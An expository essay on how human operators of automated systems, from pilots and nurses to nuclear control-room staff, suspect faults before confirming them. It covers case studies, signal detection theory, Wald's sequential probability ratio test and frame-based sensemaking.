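# How operators of automated systems suspect a fault before they can confirm it

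## Suspecting, detecting and confirming a fault

People who supervise automated systems, such as pilots watching an autopilot or operators in a nuclear plant's control room, sometimes judge that something is wrong before they can identify the problem or show that it exists. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined this since the 1960s, mostly under the names "failure detection" and "problem detection".

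A *fault* is a defect in a machine, sensor or program that can make it behave wrongly. *Suspicion* is the judgment that something may be wrong, made before the person knows the cause. *Confirmation* means establishing, by a check or further evidence, that a fault exists. *Diagnosis* means working out which fault it is and what caused it, and *correction* means dealing with the fault.

*Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) describes a nurse who suspected that a test result was wrong before she could confirm it. She had received an unusually large newborn who was pale and sweating a little, and whose hand or foot shook when she cried or moved. The nurse put a drop of the baby's blood on a test strip, which gave a blood sugar between 45 and 90. The procedure called for a laboratory test only if the value was below 45, which counted as critical. The nurse did not believe the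 reading, because large babies have low blood sugar more often than others and this one looked as if she had it. She repeated the test several times, wondering whether the strips were bad, or whether she had left the blood on too briefly or rinsed it off with hot water instead of cold. Then someone from the laboratory happened to be on the unit, and the nurse asked for a proper test, which gave a value of 25.

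The nurse suspected a fault as soon as she compared the first strip with how the baby looked. Repeating the strip test could not tell her much, because a bad batch or a mistake in her technique could have affected every reading in the same way. The laboratory test settled the question because it measured blood sugar by a different method. The diagnosis was only partial, because it confirmed that the baby had low blood sugar, as the nurse had thought, but her account does not establish why the strips read high. She gives no times, so the baby's blood sugar may also have dropped further between the strip tests and the laboratory test. She does not say whether the fault was corrected.

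Klein and colleagues took the case from interviews in which experienced people recalled difficult incidents. They warn that memory distorts such accounts and treat the accounts as a source of hypotheses. The case is therefore good evidence that suspicion can come before confirmation, but it doesn't show how often such suspicions are right.

### From the fault to the operator

In *supervisory control*, a machine does the task, and a person monitors it and steps in when needed. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* quotes Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that automation leaves an operator two general kinds of task, monitoring and taking over. The nurse was not supervising automation, since she cared for the baby by hand. But like a pilot reading an altimeter, she could not see the quantity that mattered and had to rely on a reading of it, in her case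 from a test strip.

Klein and colleagues describe a chain from a fault to the person who notices it. The fault produces symptoms, which are observable disturbances. A sensor registers the symptoms, and the person has to attend to the sensor and understand what its data could mean. Their sensors include direct ones, such as a firefighter's eyes seeing the first smoke under the eaves of a house, and indirect ones, such as a fuel gauge that drops too fast.

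Detection can fail at any stage, from the fault's first symptom to the operator's judgment of a reading. A *latent fault* has not yet produced a symptom that anyone could notice. Other faults produce symptoms that build up over years or consist of something failing to happen. A plant may have no temperature probe where the trouble starts, or a probe that reads no higher than 150°F while the real temperature climbs to 500°F. A display that updates slowly hides a trend. If an automated system picks up the early signs but does not announce them, a problem that developed slowly reaches the operator as a sudden emergency. People also easily explain away a reading from a sensor that sometimes malfunctions, even when the reading is right.

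An early simulator experiment shows that detecting a fault depends heavily on its symptoms. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of failure-detection research, describes the 1968 experiment by Vreuls and colleagues, in which pilots flew final approaches while the autopilot failed in various ways. In some failures the autopilot went dead, and in others it drifted off at a quarter of a degree per second. Pilots missed 39 of 216 dead failures and 5 of 216 drifts. Without a warning light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to notice a dead autopilot and 7.2 seconds to notice a drifting one. A dead autopilot is arguably at least as serious a fault as a drifting one, but it disturbs the flight path less, at least at first, and pilots without a warning light have only that disturbance to alert them.

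### Which part is at fault

When an operator sees something odd, the fault may be in at least three places: the machine or process under control, such as an engine that is losing power; the automation controlling it, as with Vreuls's autopilots; or the sensor or display, while everything else works. Gawron describes a 1977 experiment by Gai and Curry on faults of the last kind. Two pilots monitored fully automatic landings in a simulator, and on some approaches the experimenters put errors into the airspeed indicator or the glide-slope indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is above or below its proper descent path. The pilots noticed large errors sooner than small ones, and glide-slope errors sooner than airspeed errors. With only two pilots, the difference between instruments may not mean much.

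The location of a fault matters because the remedies differ, and some do harm when applied in the wrong place. A pilot who mistakes a false airspeed reading for a real loss of speed will push an aircraft that is flying normally off its path. The nurse faced the same choice in reverse, because the baby was in danger if the strip was wrong, and the pallor and shaking needed another explanation if it was right.

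Klein and colleagues cite a study of nuclear plant operators by Mumaw and colleagues, who found that equipment failures accumulated during normal running. Many did not threaten safety, and crews could repair them only when the unit was shut down. To read the displays correctly, the operators had to remember which sensors and components were already out of order.

Some cases fit none of the three places well. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) deals with flight-deck automation that works as designed but leaves the crew with an incomplete picture of its state. McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013), in *Understanding human management of automation errors*, mention the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, who did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and was no longer holding their altitude. An autopilot that has disengaged need not be broken. One could call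 the weak indication a defect of the display, or say that there was no fault, only a misunderstanding, but either way the crew had to notice that the aircraft was descending. Researchers have not agreed on where to draw this line, and *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023) argues that definitions both too narrow and too broad have muddled the research on how people respond.

### How researchers divide the process

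G. F. Smith (1989), discussed by Klein and colleagues, distinguished *detection*, which covers whatever first arouses concern, from *identification*, after which a person can specify the problem. Curry and Gai (1976) described three functions of people who monitor automatic systems: failure detection, failure identification and corrective action. According to Gawron, they held that errors arise at any of the three when the operator's mental model does not match reality, or when information is missing or inaccurate. McBride and colleagues define *error management* as the process of detecting, understanding and correcting an error made by automation. They group the influences on it into automation, person, task and "emergent" variables.

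The three schemes are more similar than their terms suggest. Smith's ends before correction because he was interested in how people define problems, and "understanding" in the third scheme means roughly the same as "identification" in the other two. None of them has a separate stage for confirmation. "Detection" covers both the nurse's first doubt and the laboratory's report of 25, although the two were some time apart and required different responses from her.

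Experiments often don't distinguish suspecting a fault from confirming it. In 1978 studies that Gawron reviews, Kessel and Wickens told people to press a trigger on the joystick when they detected a failure in a tracking task. A press shows that the person had enough evidence to meet their *criterion*, the level they required before reporting. One person may have pressed at the first doubt and another only when certain, but both times are called "detection times".

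People also don't always go through the steps in order. Klein and colleagues point out that detection and diagnosis often happen together, and that diagnosis is sometimes unnecessary. They also argue that in subtle cases, noticing the sign and seeing the situation differently may be a single act. Once concerned, a person may look for more information, watch more closely, tell somebody, act at once, or explain the oddity away. In *Flight Deck Disturbance Management*, a simulator study of airline pilots, Nikolic and Sarter (2007) found that pilots often noticed disturbances late, seldom diagnosed them, and recovered by generic strategies that did not depend on knowing the cause. Some of Vreuls's pilots similarly disengaged the whole autopilot. Gawron lists this as an inappropriate response, along with disengaging the wrong axis. That seems harsh, because a pilot who knows that the autopilot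 has failed but not which part of it has a fair reason to switch all of it off.

### Noticing one's own errors

The best data on how a vague suspicion differs from recognizing a particular error come from people doing statistics exercises. In *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, Allwood and Montgomery (1982) asked ten people to think aloud while they solved two problems, and instructed ten to check each substep after finishing it. The participants detected 25 of 56 errors. They most often noticed an error because a computation had produced an extreme value, which is a reason to suspect a mistake but little help in locating it. The checking instructions removed nine errors, but people tended to follow them in a routine way.

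Allwood (1984), in *Error Detection Processes in Statistical Problem Solving*, had sixteen people think aloud while solving two statistical problems and classified how each detection began. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) summarizes the results. In a *direct error hypothesis*, the solver suddenly picked out an error, sometimes well after making it. In *error suspicion*, the solver found a result strange or unexpected and questioned it without identifying an error. In a *standard check*, the solver went over the work without any particular reason to doubt it. Participants detected 69% of their errors.

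In 1987, Rizzo and colleagues applied the same categories to 1,277 errors made by sixteen people working with a database, who detected 1,097 of them. The table gives Alexander's figures for Allwood's two main error types and for the first of Rizzo's two conditions. An execution error or slip is a wrong action taken while following a correct plan, such as mistyping a digit. Solution method errors and mistakes are errors in the plan itself. In a rule-based mistake, the person applies a known rule wrongly or in the wrong situation. Knowledge-based mistakes occur when the person has no ready rule.

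| Type of error | Recognized directly | Suspected first | Standard check | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics: execution errors | 64% | 22% | 2% | 13% |
| Statistics: solution method errors | 23% | 26% | 5% | 48% |
| Database: slips and lapses | 72% | 4% | 7% | 16% |
| Database: rule-based mistakes | 42% | 35% | 9% | 14% |
| Database: knowledge-based mistakes | 15% | 57% | 10% | 18% |

(Rows do not all add up to 100%.) Suspicion led Allwood's participants to about a quarter of the execution errors they caught and about half of the method errors they caught. Rizzo's first condition shows the same pattern more strongly. In the second condition, rule-based mistakes were detected much as slips were, with 82% recognized directly, but suspicion was again the most common way to find a knowledge-based mistake, at 37%.

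A plausible reason for this is that someone who mistypes a digit knows which digit they meant, so they can see exactly what went wrong, whereas someone who chooses the wrong formula and applies it correctly has done what they intended. In the second case, only an odd result can reveal the error, and it does not show what caused it.

Catching a machine's error looks more like the second situation. Alexander describes detection as comparing feedback with a reference value. When people check their own actions, the reference is what they intended. An operator did not intend the individual steps of an autopilot or a control program and often cannot see them, so the reference has to come from an expectation of how the machine should behave. If that is right, suspicion should play a larger part in supervising machines than it did in most rows of the table. This is an extrapolation, because Allwood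 and Rizzo studied people at self-paced tasks with nothing else to attend to, and no machine in either study was at fault.

The person who made an error may also be badly placed to see it. Alexander cites a 1962 observational study in which nine nurses made 93 medication errors and noticed none of them, while the researcher's confederate caught them all. In her own analysis of aviation incident reports, most lapses and mistakes by pilots came to light only when air traffic control intervened. An operator watching a machine has the outsider's advantage of not sharing its error, but knows less about what the machine was doing. The detection rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to how many machine faults an operator will catch.

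### Hard cases

Suppose a control-room operator hears a rattle, thinks it comes from a pump and has the pump opened. The mechanics find a worn seal, but the rattle came from a loose panel nearby. Her report counts as a *hit* (a report of a fault that is really there), even though she was right by luck. It is therefore no evidence that she can tell a worn pump from a sound one. Confirming that a fault exists does not show that the operator's suspicion was based on it.

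Pilots in Vreuls's experiment sometimes noticed correctly that the autopilot had failed but named the wrong axis. A pilot who then disengaged that axis left the real failure in place.

A suspicion can also be specific before it is confirmed. Klein and colleagues describe a nurse who saw fine tremors on one side of a very premature infant and told the charge nurse she thought they were seizures. The doctors disagreed. The next night the tremors were stronger, and the baby's oxygen saturation fell with each one. On the third night she persuaded a physician, and tests found a grade 4 brain bleed, the most severe grade in premature babies. She had suspected seizures since the first night, but she needed someone else's agreement to have them checked.

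A false suspicion feels the same as a true one while it lasts. During the 1991 Gulf War, the commander of an American cruiser received a report that Iraqi forces had fired an Exocet anti-ship missile in his general direction. He prepared his crew to defend the ship. Then he noticed that no other ship in the area was sending messages about a missile, which they should all have been tracking. He concluded that the report was probably wrong, kept his defensive posture and turned most of his attention elsewhere. There was no missile. His suspicion of an attack was reasonable but false, and his later suspicion that the report was wrong was true. He could not have known this at the time, and he treated the second suspicion as unconfirmed by keeping his defences up. If only true suspicions counted as suspicions, an operator could not know whether he had one.

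False suspicions can slow operators down. Gawron reports an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) in which 39 maritime students diagnosed disturbances on a simulated ship. When some of the alarms were false, the students sampled the automated systems more often and took longer to solve the problems, partly because they dealt with the disturbances one after another.

An alarm often does not confirm a fault. Klein and colleagues note that even an apparently sensitive alarm carries little information if false alarms are frequent. Suppose an alarm sounds for every real fault and also in one normal hour out of a hundred. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours, the operator will hear about a hundred false alarms for each true one, so an alarm is a reason to check for a fault but only weak evidence of one. The evidence is weaker still when the alarm uses the same sensor as the display that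 first worried the operator, because a broken sensor will produce both the odd reading and the alarm. Like the nurse with her second and third strips, the operator then needs a measurement that does not depend on the suspect sensor.

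## Suspicion as evidence reaching a threshold

One account of suspicion treats the operator as a detector. Evidence that something is wrong rises and falls as readings come in, and the operator suspects a fault once the evidence passes a threshold. The account rests on *signal detection theory*, the statistics of telling signals from noise. In *Psychophysical Models for Signal Detection with Time Varying Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis on how people detect failures, Gai (1975) traces the terms "hit", "miss" and "false alarm" to the design of radar receivers during the Second World War. Psychologists took up the theory in the 1950s because it separates how well a person can tell a signal from noise from how readily that person reports one.

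### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose an operator checks a machine at regular intervals, and each check yields some amount of evidence for a fault. The amount varies even when the machine is healthy, because readings fluctuate and people perceive them imprecisely. In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence follows a bell curve, and a fault shifts the whole curve upwards without changing its spread. The operator reports a fault whenever the evidence exceeds the criterion. Two proportions then describe the operator's performance:

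- hit rate H = reports on faulty checks ÷ all faulty checks
- false-alarm rate F = reports on healthy checks ÷ all healthy checks

Sensitivity and criterion follow from these:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64. So d′ is the distance between the healthy curve and the faulty one, and c is the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between them. An operator with 80% hits and 5% false alarms is slightly cautious, with a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of 0.4. An operator who guessed would have equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so a d′ of zero.

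Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, give a clear example of a criterion moving while sensitivity stays much the same. They built an imperfect alert that warned student pilots of aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment, the alert went off for 36 of 46 real conflicts (78%) and 10 of 34 harmless aircraft (29%). In the other, they lowered its threshold, and it went off for 42 of the conflicts (91%) and 16 of the harmless aircraft (47%). Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.3 in the first experiment and 1.4 in the second, while the criterion (c) fell from about −0.1 to −0.6. These figures don't measure the pilots' own judgment, because the experimenters set the alert's error rates.

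### The best criterion

The best place for the criterion depends on how common faults are and on what each error costs. Let p be the probability of a fault given the evidence, C_M the cost of missing a fault and C_F the cost of a false alarm. Reporting is worthwhile when

p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F.

The evidence enters through the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable that evidence is with a fault than without one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a fault after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Putting this into the inequality shows that the operator should report a fault when the likelihood ratio exceeds

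β = [P(no fault) ÷ P(fault)] × [C_F ÷ C_M].

If faults occur in 1 of 1,000 checks and a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, β is 999. An operator with a d′ of 2.5 using this criterion would catch only about 6% of faults and raise about three false alarms in 100,000 healthy checks. A criterion that yields 80% hits and 5% false alarms has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, and is best only if a miss is about 370 times as harmful as a false alarm. That weighting may be reasonable for a suspicion, since a false one may require only a glance at a second gauge, but it is seldom reasonable for a decision to stop the plant.

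Real observers seem to adjust their criterion. As a long watch goes on, they report fewer signals and raise fewer false alarms. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on monitoring, many studies trace this to a stricter criterion rather than a loss of sensitivity, perhaps because observers learn how rare the signals are. An operator can therefore start to miss more faults without becoming less able to see them.

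Wickens and Colcombe note that designers of alerts usually set a low threshold because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm.

### What a suspicion justifies

When faults are rare, most suspicions are false, like most alarms. The table covers 100,000 checks of a machine that is faulty in 1 of every 1,000. The operator has the 80% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate from above, and follows up each suspicion with a test that detects 95% of faults and gives a false positive on 1% of healthy machines.

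| | Faulty | Healthy | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checks | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Operator suspects a fault | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| Test then comes back positive | 76 | 50 | 60% |

About 98 of every 100 suspicions are false, even though the operator is good at this task. A fault is still 16 times as likely after a suspicion as before it. A positive test then multiplies the odds by 95, which raises the probability of a fault to about 60%. A second positive result, from an independent test of the same quality, would raise it to over 99%.

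A test that shares the operator's source of error, as the nurse's repeated strips may have done, adds much less evidence. If it read the same faulty sensor and repeated the operator's mistake half the time, it would come back positive for about 2,500 healthy machines and the 76 faulty ones. A positive result would then leave the probability of a fault at only 3%.

Whether a 1.6% chance of a fault justifies acting depends on the action. Suppose an undetected fault costs 1,000 units, a shutdown costs 100 and prevents the loss, and a test costs 1. After a suspicion, carrying on costs 16 units on average and shutting down costs 100. Testing first, and shutting down only if the result is positive, costs about 4, including the cost of false positives and of faults that the test misses. The suspicion therefore justifies a test but not an immediate shutdown. It is also useful for deciding when to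 test, because testing at every check would cost about 2 units each time, twice the average cost of never testing.

Different costs can reverse this conclusion. If the fault would cost 10,000 units and there is no time for a test, carrying on costs 158 units on average, and the operator should shut down on the suspicion alone. When waiting is dangerous enough, an operator can have good reason to act on a suspicion that is too weak to justify believing there is a fault.

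### Evidence that builds up over time

Operators seldom decide from a single reading. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out in the 1940s how to decide between two hypotheses when observations arrive one at a time and the observer may stop at any point. In his *sequential probability ratio test*, the observer multiplies together the likelihood ratios of successive observations. If the product reaches an upper limit A, the observer declares a fault. If it falls to a lower limit B, the observer declares the machine healthy. In between, the observer keeps watching. The limits follow approximately from the error rates that the observer will accept:

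A = (1 − miss rate) ÷ false-alarm rate, and B = miss rate ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate).

With 5% for both errors, A is 19 and B is 1/19.

It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply ratios. Suppose a healthy reading varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault moves its average to δ. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a reading x is then

δx − δ²/2.

When the fault is present, x averages δ, so each reading adds δ² − δ²/2 = δ²/2 on average. When it is absent, x averages zero, so each reading subtracts δ²/2 on average. The limit is the natural logarithm of 19, or about 2.9. A fault that shifts the readings by one standard deviation adds 0.5 per reading and reaches the limit after roughly 6 readings. A shift half as large adds 0.125 per reading and needs roughly 24. Halving the shift makes detection about four times slower because the readings lie closer to normal and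 each one also distinguishes less well between a fault and normal variation.

A false suspicion does little harm, but a false confirmation may cause a shutdown, so the operator should require much less evidence to suspect a fault than to confirm it. Suspicion therefore comes first. As an example, suppose that suspicion begins when the accumulated likelihood ratio reaches 16, the factor by which a suspicion raised the odds in the table, and that confirmation requires a 95% probability of a fault. If faults occur in 1 of 1,000 cases, confirmation takes a ratio of about 19,000. The natural logarithms of the two thresholds are 2.8 and 9.9. With a shift of one standard deviation, the evidence reaches them after about 6 and 20 observations, and with half that shift after about 22 and 79. A smaller fault therefore also lengthens the time during which the operator suspects a fault but cannot yet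 confirm it, here from 14 observations to 57.

Evidence that accumulates in small steps has to pass the lower threshold before it reaches the higher one, though a single overwhelming observation, such as flames coming from an engine, can pass both at once. Evidence can also reach the lower threshold by chance and then fall back. On a healthy machine, at most 1 run of observations in 16 will ever reach a ratio of 16, however long the run lasts, and at most 1 in 19,000 will reach the higher threshold. Many suspicions should therefore fade without anyone acting on them.

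An operator can run a test instead of waiting for evidence to accumulate. A positive result from the test in the table adds 4.6 to the total, as much as nine average observations of a one-standard-deviation fault. The test can also help the operator tell a faulty machine from a faulty gauge, which watching the same gauge for longer cannot do.

### Gai and Curry's model of the monitoring pilot

*A Model of the Human Observer in Failure Detection Tasks* (Gai and Curry, 1976) turns Wald's test into a model of a person watching an instrument. The model's first stage is a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. It predicts each reading from the earlier ones, and the difference between the actual and predicted readings is the *residual*. Residuals scatter around zero while the instrument works, and a fault shifts their average. The second stage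 adds up the residuals, subtracting a small constant each time, and declares a failure when the total reaches a limit. A reading can be too high or too low, so the model keeps a separate total for each direction.

Wald's test assumes that a fault is either present from the start or absent throughout, but an instrument usually works for a while and then fails. While the instrument was working, the total would sink far below zero, and evidence of a later failure would first have to cancel that deficit. Gai therefore adopts a remedy that Chien proposed in 1972, resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. This speeds up detection but causes more false alarms, so the model also needs a higher limit.

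Gai had first tried a simpler idea, that people respond only to the latest residual. But the residual when they pressed the button, allowing for reaction time, was unremarkable. This is some of the more direct evidence that the observers were accumulating information.

In a laboratory test of the model, two graduate students watched a bar wander around a horizontal line on a screen and pressed one of two buttons when they thought its average position had moved up or down. The moves came in four sizes, the largest six times the smallest. One student took 20.9 seconds on average to notice the smallest move and 4.2 seconds to notice the largest, and the other took 17.0 and 3.1. Halving the size of the move roughly doubled the time taken to notice it.

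In Wald's test with a known shift, halving the shift would have quadrupled the detection time. The difference arises because the students did not know how large the next move would be, and the model isn't given the size either. Wald suggested that an observer who doesn't know the size of the fault should assume some value θ. Each reading x then adds θx − θ²/2 to the total, an average of θ(δ − θ/2) when the true shift is δ. For shifts much larger than θ/2, this average grows in proportion to δ, not δ², so halving the shift only doubles the time. As the true shift approaches θ/2, the total almost stops growing and a fault can go unnoticed for a very long time. The fourfold rule therefore applies to an ideal observer who knows what size of fault to expect.

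The students also watched moves that grew steadily from zero. If people add up residuals, halving the growth rate should increase detection time by about 41% (a factor of √2). The actual increase was 33% to 39% in the comparisons the data allow.

In a third session, they had only ten seconds per trial and were told that a change would certainly occur. Their average time to notice the smallest move fell to under five seconds. Part of that drop comes from the time limit, since the change came about four seconds into the trial and left only about six seconds to notice it. The model matched the results only after Gai let its false-alarm rate rise as time ran out, along a curve chosen for the best fit. People may well lower their criterion as a deadline approaches, but a curve chosen to fit the results is weak evidence that they do.

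#### The simulator test

The automatic landing experiment already described, in which observers noticed large instrument errors sooner than small ones, applied the model to flying. *Failure detection by pilots during automatic landing* (Gai and Curry, 1975) reports good agreement between the model and the data. The thesis describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Each run covered the last ten miles of an approach in a Boeing 707 simulator. In 90% of the runs, either the glide-slope indicator or the airspeed indicator developed an error. When the observer noticed the error, he pressed a button, which ended the run, and then wrote down which instrument had failed and how he could tell.

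For sudden errors, average detection times ranged from 5.0 to 16.4 seconds on the glide-slope indicator and from 6.3 to 25.4 seconds on the airspeed indicator, depending on the observer and the size of the error. When the disturbances were slower and airspeed errors developed gradually, the averages for airspeed rose to between 20 and 62 seconds. The model can account for a difference between instruments by adding noise to each reading in inverse proportion to the share of time the pilot gives that instrument. In Gai's example, a pilot gives 40% of his attention to the glide slope and 10% to the airspeed, so the airspeed reading has four times as much added noise as the glide-slope reading.

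The fit is less impressive than "good agreement" suggests. There were only two observers, and although Gawron calls both pilots, one had no practical flight experience, according to the thesis. Gai set the model's false-alarm rate from the observers' own false alarms, and for the second set of runs he also adjusted the assumed size of the fault to obtain a good fit. The data support the idea that people accumulate evidence, but two observers and a model with adjustable settings are not enough to show that people use this particular calculation. Nine runs in ten contained a failure, which gave the observers good reason to use a low criterion, so their detection times were probably shorter than a pilot's would be on an ordinary flight.

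Other simulator studies fit the general pattern better than the exact model. Gawron reports a 1997 study in which Beringer and Harris gave 24 pilots four kinds of malfunction. Pilots responded to a violent roll within 1.1 to 4.9 seconds, but took between 12.7 and 263 seconds to respond to a slowly drifting attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is level. Responses to a slow pitch change of 0.2 degrees per second took between 0.33 and 73.7 seconds. The fastest of these was presumably luck, because the nose had moved by less than a tenth of a degree. An average for the drifting indicator would obscure the fact that at least one pilot flew for more than four minutes on false information.

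### Cowan's accumulating discrepancies

D. A. Cowan proposed a similar account for management in 1986, without the mathematics. As Klein and colleagues summarize it, people compare the situation they perceive with the one they want. In a first stage, called gestation or latency, discrepancies between the two build up unnoticed. Once the discrepancies pass a threshold, the person notices them and, in a second stage called categorization, decides whether they are a problem. A manager might overlook one late delivery and one complaint but start to worry after a third small irregularity.

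In Cowan's account, an observer can combine discrepancies of quite different kinds, and can notice something and then decide that it is not a problem. Gai and Curry's account leaves this out, as their observer has only one or two instruments to watch and a button to press. But Cowan's account doesn't specify how much each discrepancy counts, or whether reassuring signs offset worrying ones, so it makes no predictions about time that an experiment could test. Klein and colleagues also point out that Cowan did not base the account on empirical data or on analyses of real cases.

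Cowan measures discrepancy by comparing what a person observes with what the person desires, while Gai and Curry compare it with what the person expects. Expectation seems the better standard for detecting faults. In turbulence, an aircraft's speed constantly departs from the desired value, and a pilot who expects this has no reason to suspect the airspeed indicator.

### What the observer must already know

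The main objection to all threshold accounts is that they don't explain how something comes to count as evidence in the first place. Wald's test requires the observer to know in advance how readings behave with and without the fault. Klein and colleagues found that accumulation of evidence did not fit the incidents they reviewed. They argue that a person's knowledge and expectations determine what counts as a cue and whether the person notices it.

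The experiments could not answer this objection because they gave participants knowledge that a control-room operator facing an unfamiliar fault lacks. Before the test, Gai told the observers in the simulator which two instruments might fail and showed them two normal landings and one failure of each instrument. The students who watched the bar had seen samples and knew that every trial contained a change.

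The observer needs to know much less than the objection implies. Wald's remedy for an unknown fault size works here too. An observer can choose the smallest departure worth noticing and will then also detect larger ones, even without having seen them before. The observer does need to know what normal behaviour to expect, and in Gai and Curry's model that knowledge belongs to the first stage, the filter. Two people can look at the same gauge, use the same threshold and reach different conclusions, because one predicts its readings better and so gets more informative residuals.

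I find no fault with this reply as far as simple shifts in a reading are concerned.

The model works less well for other kinds of faults. Suppose a glide-slope needle sticks at the centre of its scale while the aircraft is on the right path. The residuals stay close to zero, so neither of the model's totals grows. A pilot who knows that the needle normally quivers may still notice that it is too steady. An engineer could add a test for readings that vary too little, but only after realizing that steadiness can be a symptom.

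## Suspicion as a change in how the situation is understood

A pilot worries about a steady needle only if they expect it to quiver. Klein and colleagues put this dependence on expectation at the centre of their account of suspicion. They argue that a person often notices a subtle sign of trouble only by seeing the whole situation differently, so noticing the sign and beginning to suspect a problem are a single step. They propose this as an alternative to Cowan's account, in which discrepancies accumulate.

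### Two nurses and one baby

Their main example comes from an experienced nurse who was training a new colleague in a neonatal intensive care unit. The trainee had nearly finished her orientation and was caring for a baby largely on her own. Near the end of a shift, the instructor walked past the incubator and noticed that the baby's colour was off, its skin was mottled and its belly looked slightly rounded. She checked the chart, which showed an unstable temperature, and saw that the baby's heel was still bleeding several minutes after being pricked for a blood sample. When asked, the trainee said the baby seemed rather sleepy. The instructor went straight to the doctor, who started antibiotics and ordered cultures to look for an infection.

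The trainee had also noticed that the baby's temperature had fallen at each of four readings, and she had turned up the heat in the incubator. She thought the baby was getting cold, while the instructor, who considered the temperature together with the mottled skin and the bleeding, thought the baby was getting sick. Klein and colleagues identify the illness as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, although the nurse's account does not include the culture results. They think the trainee could probably have told mottled skin from normal skin, but missed its meaning because she had no picture of a septic baby to fit it into.

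They place the instructor's suspicion at her first glance, before she had looked at the chart or the heel. What she found afterwards worried her more, and she called the doctor only then. So most of the evidence accumulated between her first suspicion and her decision to raise the alarm.

The instructor had more experience than the trainee, but she also hadn't been looking after the baby as it changed, as the trainee had. Either difference could explain why only the instructor suspected an infection, and this case alone is not enough to tell which.

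### The argument

Klein and colleagues do not set out their reasoning as numbered premises, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. People do not perceive faults directly. They perceive sights, sounds and readings, and have to infer the fault.
2. A reading is a symptom only in comparison with what the person expects.
3. Those expectations come from the person's *frame*, the explanation of the situation that they currently hold.
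4. If the frame is that all is well, it usually supplies an innocent explanation for a subtle sign, or gives the person no reason to look at it.
5. To see a subtle sign as a sign of trouble, the person must therefore at least be entertaining another frame, in which it means trouble.
6. In subtle cases, then, noticing the sign and reinterpreting the situation are the same act, and people who miss the problem have usually failed to reinterpret, not failed to see.

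The claim that a person needs another frame is doubtful. Someone can find a reading odd because it conflicts with the current frame, even with no alternative in mind. Klein and colleagues themselves hold that the important discrepancy is between what people observe and what they expect, and people need only the current frame to notice it. The claim is more convincing when the current frame already accounts for the reading. The trainee expected a chilly baby's temperature to fall, so nothing in the chart surprised her, and only the thought of an infection could have made the four readings look alarming. The argument is therefore strongest for signs that people can easily explain, which may well include many of the dangerous ones.

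### Evidence from something that did not happen

The cruiser commander doubted the report of an Exocet missile because he had heard no warnings from the other ships. No display could have shown him that warnings were missing, because a quiet radio looks the same whether or not anyone should be talking. He noticed the silence because he expected the other ships to warn him.

How strongly silence counts against a missile depends on how likely a report would have been if the missile were real. Four nearby ships might each have a 70% chance of reporting a real missile in the time the commander waited. If those chances are independent, all four would stay silent about a real missile only 0.8% of the time (0.3 to the fourth power). Silence would then be more than 120 times as likely without a missile as with one. If each ship had only a 10% chance of reporting, silence would be about 1.5 times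 as likely without a missile, so the commander would have learned almost nothing from it.

The evidence is also weaker if a single radio fault could have silenced all four ships. A 5% chance of such a fault reduces the factor of 120 to about 17. That is still strong evidence against a missile, but the reduction gave the commander good reason to keep his defences up, which he did.

Machine operators can use the same kind of evidence. An operator who knows that a pump should start 30 seconds after a valve opens can become suspicious if it hasn't started after 40 seconds, even if every panel reading is within limits.

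### Holding a frame and questioning it

According to *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, people always begin with some perspective, however minimal. This perspective, or frame, can be a story, map or script, for example. People use data to build a frame, and the frame then guides which data they look for and what they treat as data. Klein and colleagues, who apply this theory to suspicion, say that people may elaborate a frame, question it, compare it with another, replace it, or preserve it by explaining away whatever does not fit. Suspicion begins when someone questions the frame, that is, when they doubt that they have understood what is going on.

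Sometimes the evidence contradicts the frame so plainly that anyone would question it. Klein and colleagues call such evidence a *framebreaker*. In a naval exercise, another cruiser's crew expected a raid by about 40 aircraft. When six appeared, the commander took them for the first wave and sent fighters to meet them. Then more than 30 aircraft came in from a different direction. The first six had been a feint, and by then the cruiser could no longer intercept the main raid at a safe range.

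When the evidence is subtler, much depends on what Klein and his co-authors call *stance*, the attitude a person brings to the situation. It ranges from denying that anything could go wrong to overreacting to every small change. In half of the neonatal incidents they reviewed, the nurse was already on the alert for trouble. In O'Reilly's interview *Richard Cook and David Woods on successful anomaly response*, Woods, one of Klein's co-authors, recalls that NASA's mission control in its heyday treated every discrepancy as an anomaly until proven otherwise. In signal detection terms, an organization that works this way has chosen a very low criterion. Woods accepts that most discrepancies may be noise, so such an organization has to carry out many investigations that find nothing.

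### Explaining away and fixation

Explaining away a discrepancy is often right. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, point out that some conflicting data are false alarms, which a good diagnostician should discount. They add that someone who shifts attention to every new signal may never form a coherent picture.

An innocent explanation can be plausible but wrong. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. An indicator light led the operators to think the valve had closed. The drain pipe below it was hot, which should have warned them, but the pipe usually ran hot because one of the valves leaked slightly. The shift supervisor later testified that he had thought the heat was left over from the valve's brief, normal opening. Water escaped for 2 hours and 22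 minutes before anyone closed a backup valve.

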